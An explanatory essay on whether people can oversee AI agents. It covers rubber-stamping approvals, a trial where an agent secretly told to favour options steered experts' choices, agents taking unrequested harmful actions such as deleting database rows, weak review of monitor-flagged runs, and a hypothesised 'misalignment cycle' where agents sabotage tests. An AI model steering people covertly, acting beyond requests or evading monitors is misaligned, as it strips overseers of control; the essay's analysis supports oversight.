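*Competence* means being able to recognise a wrong order. The manager can judge a price, but a dentist is better placed to judge whether a new glove is safe for a patient with a latex allergy. Skill in a neighbouring field may not be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced software developer who relies too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

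Reviewers also need enough time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan school, observes that the people who check an algorithm's decisions to ban Gmail accounts work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review. If forty requests are waiting and the manager has an hour, he has ninety seconds for each, including any walk to the stockroom. Acting on a problem takes time too. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that.

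The manager has no *real option to refuse* if the request arrives on Wednesday evening and the gloves run out on Thursday. Refusing would mean sending patients home, so he will approve almost any gloves. The agent's €250 stopgap purchase restores his option to refuse, but the owner could undermine it by paying him a bonus for clearing the queue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

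A manager could have all of this and still click "approve" without reading. *Attention* is the condition that researchers have measured most directly.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared people's approvals with the automatic check that would replace them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the prompt's text had changed.

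Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other two figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
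| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been independent of the check's. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Requiring a person to approve every command therefore adds very little to this check. A person who sees only the few cases that a check marks as doubtful might do better, but the study did not test that.

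People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers, since Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue is also a plausible explanation, and so is learning, because someone who has approved fifty harmless commands has good evidence that the next one will be harmless.

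The testers may have been careless because none of their own work was at risk, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being watched. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. These factors make 13.6% a doubtful estimate for other people doing other work, but they don't easily explain away a gap of 75 percentage points.

People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a preregistered comparison of ways to approve an agent's actions. Participants in its human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, so they stopped about 60%. Each of them faced seven such actions rather than one, which may have kept them alert. The owner of the dental practice therefore can't assume that her manager stops 13.6% of wrong orders,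 or 60%, and would have to measure how many he stops.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar contrast between kinds of approval. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users may often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Still, a plan describes what the agent is going to do, and the user is the best judge of whether that is what they asked for. A shell command is one of dozens or hundreds in a day, and many users would rather not see them. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions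 started with the checks off.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in each mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At every level of severity, harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested were more common in flagged sessions with manual approval than in those in auto mode. Severe ones, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

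This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flags more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share with severe harm will be lower there even if auto mode is no safer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system, but not if the reviewer has already answered fifty prompts that afternoon.

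### Eighty-six per cent

People can overlook a dangerous command, but they can also think hard about a question and still end up with the agent's answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that researchers had covertly told their agent to favour. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic summarised in October 2026 in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*.

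Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, each used Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative wanted to know whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The analysts had to decide whether to measure harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, whether to study the enrolled farms or the whole membership, and whether to count every farm equally or by how much it produced. Both options were defensible in each case. For each of these decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data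 clearly pointed the other way.

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it. If approving a proposal counts as deciding only when the analyst would have rejected the opposite one, then chance settled roughly seven in ten of the choices by determining which side the agent took.

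The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's sides on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An organisation that reserves the final decision for a person may therefore give that person little control over the outcome if an agent has shaped the earlier steps.

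Most of the analysts did not acknowledge this influence afterwards. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a commentary on the trial, the data scientist Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence. He also points out that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on choices its author barely considered.

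These people had relevant training, enough time and complete freedom to disagree, but the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. On 39% of the decisions, the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, KIberblick reports. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

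Not all of this is error. Both options were defensible, and a patient who follows a doctor's advice has still made a choice. The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and a median time of 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. But the comparison group was not random. It consisted of eleven people who chose to work without the agent, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so 55% would be six of them.

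The trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which ordinary agents are not told to do. An agent without that instruction was hardly neutral either, since it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, their agreement could look like independent confirmation when they have all taken the same advice.

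People generally intend to keep control. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 58.7% of 392 trials, rejected its help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they kept control 79.3% of the time. The analysts in the coin-flip trial would probably have said that they kept control too. But a person who chooses to verify the AI's work still needs something to check it against.

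### Automation bias and loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing. Operators are there to step in when the system fails, but this leaves them less prepared to do so. A manager at the dental practice who has not ordered gloves himself for two years may no longer know what they cost or how many boxes a normal month takes, which would make him a worse reviewer than he was on the agent's first day.

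*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can appear on the first day of use and affects experts as well as beginners. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the aid. Six is a small sample, but these were the readers an employer would have picked as reviewers. The same article describes estate agents who valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but unlike the students, the agents largely denied it.

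People can also trust machines too little. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), 227 radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the predictions as independent of that information, though the two overlapped. The researchers concluded that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person with the AI's help. Having a doctor review the AI's prediction in every case could therefore produce worse diagnoses than dividing the cases between them.

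Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person supervising an agent is usually also trying to get a job done, and has to follow plans, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, as when developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code must be correct if it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and awareness of the situation that they need to catch mistakes, and newcomers may never acquire them.

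Careless approval may reinforce itself, because developers often train and evaluate models using people's approvals. If a tired reviewer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries and the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour more such summaries. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever it is easier to measure whether reviewers approved than whether they checked carefully.

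Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They answer that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can mislead them further. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reject this partly because training those models would rely on feedback from the same tired reviewers.

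Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Anthropic's testers became less likely to catch a dangerous command as a single session went on, which fits the claim about fatigue. The claim that months of supervising agents erode people's skill rests more on studies of other automation, developers' own accounts and early findings about brain activity in people who write essays with AI. We can infer little from those findings about whether a manager can spot the wrong glove size. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, though a plausible one. A study that followed the same reviewers for a year and regularly tested what they catch would provide much better evidence.

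### Green's critique of oversight policies

Policymakers often require a person to oversee an algorithm without checking whether anyone can do it. Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that, on the evidence, people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm as a result, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm without fixing it. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

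Later work has supported his first objection in several settings, including the radiology experiment and Anthropic's study. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a 2026 literature review, also concludes that algorithms can change how people weigh evidence even when a person keeps the formal authority. It adds that researchers have concentrated on the official who uses the system and neglected the person whose case is being decided. An official's careful review of a benefits claim is of limited use to a claimant who can't find out the reasons for the decision or challenge them.

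But people can improve the result. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in them. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams led by ChatGPT, but no better than teams without it. The people in those teams did the checking themselves, which is different from approving someone else's check.

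Agents can also make reviewers better. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort through suspicious emails reported by employees. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate than the control group's. Both the agent's ordering of the queue and its explanations contributed to these gains. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the product, but the design was randomised. The task also suits human review unusually well. The agent puts likely threats at the top, so analysts don't have to search through many harmless emails to find a bad one, and each email has a right answer that they know how to find.

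This evidence is more consistent with Green's proposal than with a blanket claim that oversight fails. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task, the order in which cases arrive and what the reviewer can check, so anyone relying on a reviewer should test that specific arrangement.

### What might improve review

The obvious remedy is to ask for fewer, larger approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing it all to the reviewer. The evidence is encouraging but indirect. People reject plans far more often than commands, and they catch fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but neither finding comes from an experiment that compared reviewing single actions with reviewing batches. A reviewer can also miss one bad item among thirty good ones, and the agent may not follow an approved plan. The dental practice could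 combine the week's large orders into one Friday list, but the manager should still see anything unusual separately, such as a new brand of glove.

The case for *independent context* is stronger. The manager could write down what he thinks the practice needs before he opens the agent's request, or have a hygienist count the boxes on the shelf. Recording an opinion first should reduce anchoring. In the coin-flip trial, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one on 77% of the decisions. But when the agent disagreed with participants, 60% switched, so a first opinion may not last. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, though their trial tested neither change. For an order of gloves, the shelf count is the better remedy because the agent's arguments can't change it.

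*Deliberate friction* makes the reviewer think before approving. The agent's software might require the manager to type the glove size, or ask him what would have to be true for the order to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like such systems less, even when the systems reduce overreliance. Many Claude Code users have turned off a much milder kind of friction, so a reviewer who can remove the extra step probably will.

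Extra thinking can also backfire if it comes at the wrong time. In the experiment on permission policies, participants who wrote their own rules for the agent in advance approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were then prompted about, compared with 40.3% in the human-in-the-loop condition. Part of this difference may be selection, because their rules may already have blocked the actions they disliked most. But in the initial randomised sample of 94 people, the rule-writers also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risks. The owner of the dental practice, who wrote her rules months ago, could easily feel the same.

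Rotation and breaks are meant to keep reviewers fresh. In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught fell from 17% at the start of a session to 5%, which suggests that these measures could help. But even if every prompt went to somebody at the start of a session, reviewers would still miss about 83% of the dangerous commands. Rotation between tasks may do more over the long run. A manager who places the orders himself one week in six keeps up his knowledge of prices and quantities, which addresses Bainbridge's problem as well as fatigue. Little direct evidence exists yet on how often reviewers of AI agents would need to rotate.

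An organisation can test whether any of these remedies works by using *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes planted among the real requests, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The US Transportation Security Administration already projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the regulator knows, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do the same, including by planting flawed proposals for the decisions that people are supposed to keep.

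They found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who work behind an AI company's automatic monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The 1,053 testers in effect took a seeded-error test, but they took it as ordinary users, not as the specialists who make a company's final check.

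The owner of the dental practice could plant twenty wrong orders over a year, disabling the supplier's checkout for those orders so that approving one buys nothing. If the manager caught three, his true detection rate would probably lie between 3% and 38%. Even this wide range would show that he is not the near-perfect reviewer she may have been counting on. The mistakes need to resemble the ones the agent really makes, or he will only learn to recognise the planted ones. She should tell him that tests will happen, even though he may then be more careful than usual, because secret monitoring could damage his trust in her. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training, and warn that employers could misuse the scores to judge performance.

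Seeded errors can't reveal the kind of influence found in the coin-flip trial, because neither option there was wrong. To measure that influence, the owner would have to copy the trial, for example by having the agent make an honest case for one of two equally good glove brands, picked at random each time. If the manager tended to buy whichever brand the agent argued for, the agent would be choosing the brand. She might not mind that for gloves. But if the seeded orders showed that he also missed real mistakes, she would have to stop counting his approval as protection and lower the limits on what the agent can propose.

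## Which decisions should stay with people, and which the law keeps there

The owner's tests could also favour the agent. Suppose a year of records shows that it chooses gloves better than the manager does. The owner should then raise its limits and give the manager something else to do, because she wanted his approval only to prevent losses. Now suppose the practice can no longer afford two receptionists, and the agent has predicted employees' performance more accurately than the owner has. Many people would still want the owner to decide which receptionist to lay off.

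A *reserved decision* is one that people keep however capable or confident the agent is. For other decisions, the agent may act alone once its chance of being right exceeds the autonomy threshold, such as 0.998, but a reserved decision stays with a person even if that chance is 1.

The two kinds of rule can look the same from the outside. The owner never lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details because of the risk of fraud, though the rule looks like a reserved decision. If her bank started checking the name on every account, she might well hand the task over. A rough test is whether she would keep the rule after seeing proof that the agent does better than a person.

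She also has to settle how much the agent may contribute to a decision she reserves. In the coin-flip trial, the agent's influence on earlier choices largely carried through to the final recommendation, so if she asks the agent to rank the two receptionists, she has already let it make part of the decision. She could let the agent collect rotas and attendance records but forbid it to compare the two people.

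### Somebody has to answer for the decision

The receptionist who loses her job is owed an explanation from somebody who can defend the choice and would lose something if the defence failed. An agent can write an explanation, but it has no job, licence or savings to lose. People can honestly defend only decisions they made, or at least understood and could have refused, so a person has to make this decision.

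The premise about what people can defend is open to doubt. A hospital's chief executive answers for operations she could not perform herself. The owner could likewise tell the receptionist that she chose the system carefully, tested it on past cases and had good grounds to trust it. If that counts as answering for a decision, the argument supports her command over how the system is used but doesn't require her to make each decision.

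The system's general record of accuracy probably does count as a reason for an order of gloves. But the receptionist wants to know why the practice chose her, and that record doesn't explain it. The argument is therefore strongest where someone is owed reasons specific to their own case.

### Public power needs human authorisation

Governments can fine people, take away their licences and lock them up. In a democracy, officials may do this because their authority comes from voters, through statutes and ministers, and voters can remove the people at the top. Each official must use their own judgement in the decisions the law gives them, and a superior must be able to instruct or discipline them. An AI agent holds no public office, so it has no authority to use these powers by itself.

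A legislature could reply that it can authorise a machine as easily as an official. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue fully automated decisions if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment. Excluding discretionary decisions was easy to defend when software could only apply fixed rules. AI agents can weigh circumstances, so the claim that software can't exercise discretion is now much weaker, and anyone who wants to keep the exclusion has to defend it on grounds of authority.

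Insisting on a human decision-maker can also hurt the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case before Australia's Full Federal Court, the tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum would settle his debt, and he paid it. The majority held that no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the remaining interest, so the tax office had made no such decision and could still claim the money. One judge dissented. A rule that only people can decide therefore needs a second rule that stops an authority from disowning messages its software sends.

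A parliament could in principle pass a law letting an agent make even discretionary decisions. But if it also gave up the power to repeal that law, voters could no longer change the arrangement. On this argument, the decisions that most clearly belong with people are whether to grant an agent authority and whether to take it back.

### People are owed a human decision about themselves

A court that convicts someone, or an official who refuses someone asylum, is judging a person. On this argument, respect for that person requires a hearing before someone who can be moved by what they say, including about circumstances no rule anticipated. To be moved in the right way, the listener must understand what it means to lose a home or be separated from a child. An agent processes the account without this understanding, so even an accurate decision by an agent cannot replace that hearing.

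Keeping decisions with people may lead to many more errors. Suppose officials get 10% of asylum claims wrong and an agent would get 6% wrong. Out of 10,000 claims, keeping the officials means 400 more wrong decisions. A hearing is little comfort to someone whom an official then wrongly sends back to a dangerous country, and an official with ninety seconds per file can't give a real hearing anyway. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might be the better protection.

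Philosophers also disagree about whether machines could understand such things. But the argument can still hold despite both objections if the right belongs to the claimant, who may waive it. People who care most about accuracy could accept the agent's decision, and others could ask for a person to look at the case afresh. This works less well when a decision concerns two people who want different things, such as parents in a custody case.

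### Some mistakes may be impossible to correct

AI companies can't yet show that an agent will reliably pursue the goals they intend. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Some decisions, such as how to train the next model, how to test it and how closely to monitor it, also affect whether anyone can correct a mistake later. People should keep these decisions for now, because handing one over too early could make a mistake permanent, while handing it over too late usually only causes delay.

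Pistillo and colleagues call the danger a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent helps train a more capable successor, which inherits its aims and then helps train another. Each generation could also sabotage the tests that would expose the problem.

People could also lose control more gradually. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people would know they had started to lose the ability to shape their own future. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep all their legal power over those systems and still not know how to use it.

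*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* questions whether handing decisions to AI systems would be permanent, since the systems might later hand them back. But that depends on their willingness, which is in doubt. The essay itself concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

A harder objection is that waiting can also do permanent harm. If AI systems drive more safely than people, each year of delay causes avoidable deaths. This is a good reason to hand over driving, because a manufacturer can recall a faulty model and people can take the wheel again. The argument is much weaker for the testing of new AI models, where a mistake may leave people unable to detect it.

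Strictly speaking, this argument doesn't reserve any decisions for people, because it stops applying once people can verify what an agent will do. It sets a threshold for people's evidence about the agent, regardless of how confident the agent is. Anyone who relies on the argument should be able to say what evidence would be enough.

### When the signature is empty

All four arguments assume that the person really decides, and the evidence on rubber-stamping shows how often that assumption fails. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) uses the term *decision-handoff* for cases in which people keep formal control while an AI system in effect decides. One example is a programmer who accepts whatever Claude suggests unless they can see within two seconds that it is absurd. Another is a fictional superintelligence that must obey a human committee but makes nearly all the important decisions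 itself.

Signing a decision without reviewing it gives a dismissed receptionist someone to complain to, but no reasons for the dismissal. It doesn't give an asylum seeker a hearing or protect against an agent with bad aims. It does preserve the formal chain of public authority, which may be why it appeals to governments. An organisation that wants people to review its reserved decisions properly should probably keep the list short, because every routine approval added to it leaves less time for the important ones.

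### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, comes closest to a general right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissing a receptionist has legal effects, so the owner can't simply let the agent do it.

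An organisation may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. A human reviewer might therefore become involved only after the automated decision, and only if somebody asks.

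The EU's data-protection authorities have said in guidance that a decision still counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 if the human involvement is only token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, dismissals proposed by an agent are still solely automated if a manager simply approves every one. To prove that, though, a regulator would have to find out what the manager does before approving them.

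The EU Court of Justice widened the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan on the basis of SCHUFA's score. She asked the agency for details of how it had calculated the score, but it declined, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank generally wouldn't know. The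 Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

The ruling matters for agents because a decision may count as automated even if a person gives the final approval. Suppose a software firm scores the practice's staff and the owner always dismisses whoever scores lowest. On the Court's reasoning, the firm may have made an automated decision even though the owner signed the letter. The Court did not say how strongly somebody must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. It surely applies if the owner follows the score in 95% of cases, but it's unclear whether it applies at 70%.

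In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. One change would make clear that a firm may use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software intended for decisions about recruitment, dismissal, credit, exam results or asylum, as well as safety components in some regulated products. An agent intended to choose which receptionist to dismiss is therefore high-risk, while one that orders gloves is not.

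The Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, who uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and stop it safely.

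The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. When a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people.

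Most of these duties put a human on the loop, meaning that someone must be able to intervene but nobody has to approve each decision. The clearest exception is *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

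The two people must check "separately", so the second check should be more than a repeat of the first, but a recital of the Act allows one of them to be the system's operator. The requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, though these are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

Article 26 also restricts police who use an AI system to search recorded footage. They may not rely solely on the system's output for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. To use the system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours.

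None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, mainly because the technical standards were late and the national authorities weren't ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms the two new starting dates.

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
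| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the system's type and model, including copies sold later, so an employer could buy a new copy of an old dismissal tool in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Whether an older agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

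The 2026 amendments changed neither article, but the Commission may now limit the requirements of Article 14 for regulated products where other EU law already gives equal protection. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must write corresponding rules for it that apply by 2 August 2028.

### What "effective" leaves open

The Act describes what overseers must be able to do but not how well they must do it. It sets no minimum detection rate, maximum caseload or minimum time per case. Even if a provider builds a clear screen and a stop button, and a deployer trains its reviewers and gives them full authority, those reviewers might still catch only 13.6% of the dangerous cases. It is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight.

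The wording on automation bias has a similar weakness. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but awareness may not protect them, just as expertise did not protect the analysts in the coin-flip trial.

Some flexibility is reasonable, since one detection rate could hardly suit both exam marking and border control. Article 14 requires measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Commission must write guidelines on both articles, and Spain's AI supervisory agency has already published its own *Human oversight guideline*. Guidelines could usefully require deployers to show that their overseers catch planted errors, similar to what Green proposed for government algorithms.

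Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) adds that an overseer who finds a problem needs the time, authority and resources to act on it, and an organisation in which somebody is accountable. It recommends that builders let users constrain agents before the agents start work, and that deployers secure a right to the records of any incident. Article 26 of the EU AI Act mentions authority and support, but a court may have to decide how much of each is enough, for example for a reviewer with forty cases an hour.

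### The use of force

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

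The directive requires human command over the use of a weapon, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that human judgement can cover the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

It does reserve a much earlier decision for senior officials, who must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks and don't select people as targets. That exemption is sensible, because a sailor with a few seconds to approve each interception would only add delay.

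The same flexibility is harder to defend for a weapon that searches for and attacks people in a city. The commander who released it exercised some judgement, but the directive sets no limit on how many hours or square kilometres that judgement may cover. The directive is also a department policy, which a later secretary can rewrite without an act of Congress.

The best-known international statement on reserving a decision for people rather than AI came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and doesn't cover the systems that inform the decision. A president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI-written assessment to go on would have formal control but might have no basis for doubting it. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had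 a basis for doubt in 1983, when his computers showed five incoming American missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

### What AI companies are handing over

AI companies face these questions inside their own laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the process by which these companies delegate AI research and development to agents until humans no longer direct, execute, review or authorise any of it. They divide Handoff into three parts, which are moving at different speeds.

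People have delegated execution to AI agents more than any other part of their work. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude also led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve.

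Review is also moving away from people. Going by OpenAI's figures, people review between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' internal runs. At Anthropic the share is smaller, at most about one in a million. Monitors there flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged records each week.

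These shares count only dedicated safety review, not the reading engineers do as they use an agent's work. They also don't measure safety directly. Fifty records could reveal more than 50,000 random ones if the monitors flag the right fifty. But the monitors may overlook the same problems as the agents they check, and a person who sees only flagged records can't discover what the monitors missed.

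Decision-making has shifted to AI agents less than any other part of research. People still set the broad direction, and senior staff make the major decisions to go ahead or stop. Pistillo and colleagues expect the pressure on these people to grow, because the slowest step limits the whole process. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If nobody had to answer, the same work could finish in a fifth of the time. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a person was setting the direction. The companies expect to complete the shift to agents in 2027 or 2028.

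Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose which decisions they will not delegate. Their examples include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and pausing development on safety grounds. A company would also report how often its staff override deliberately flawed proposals, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

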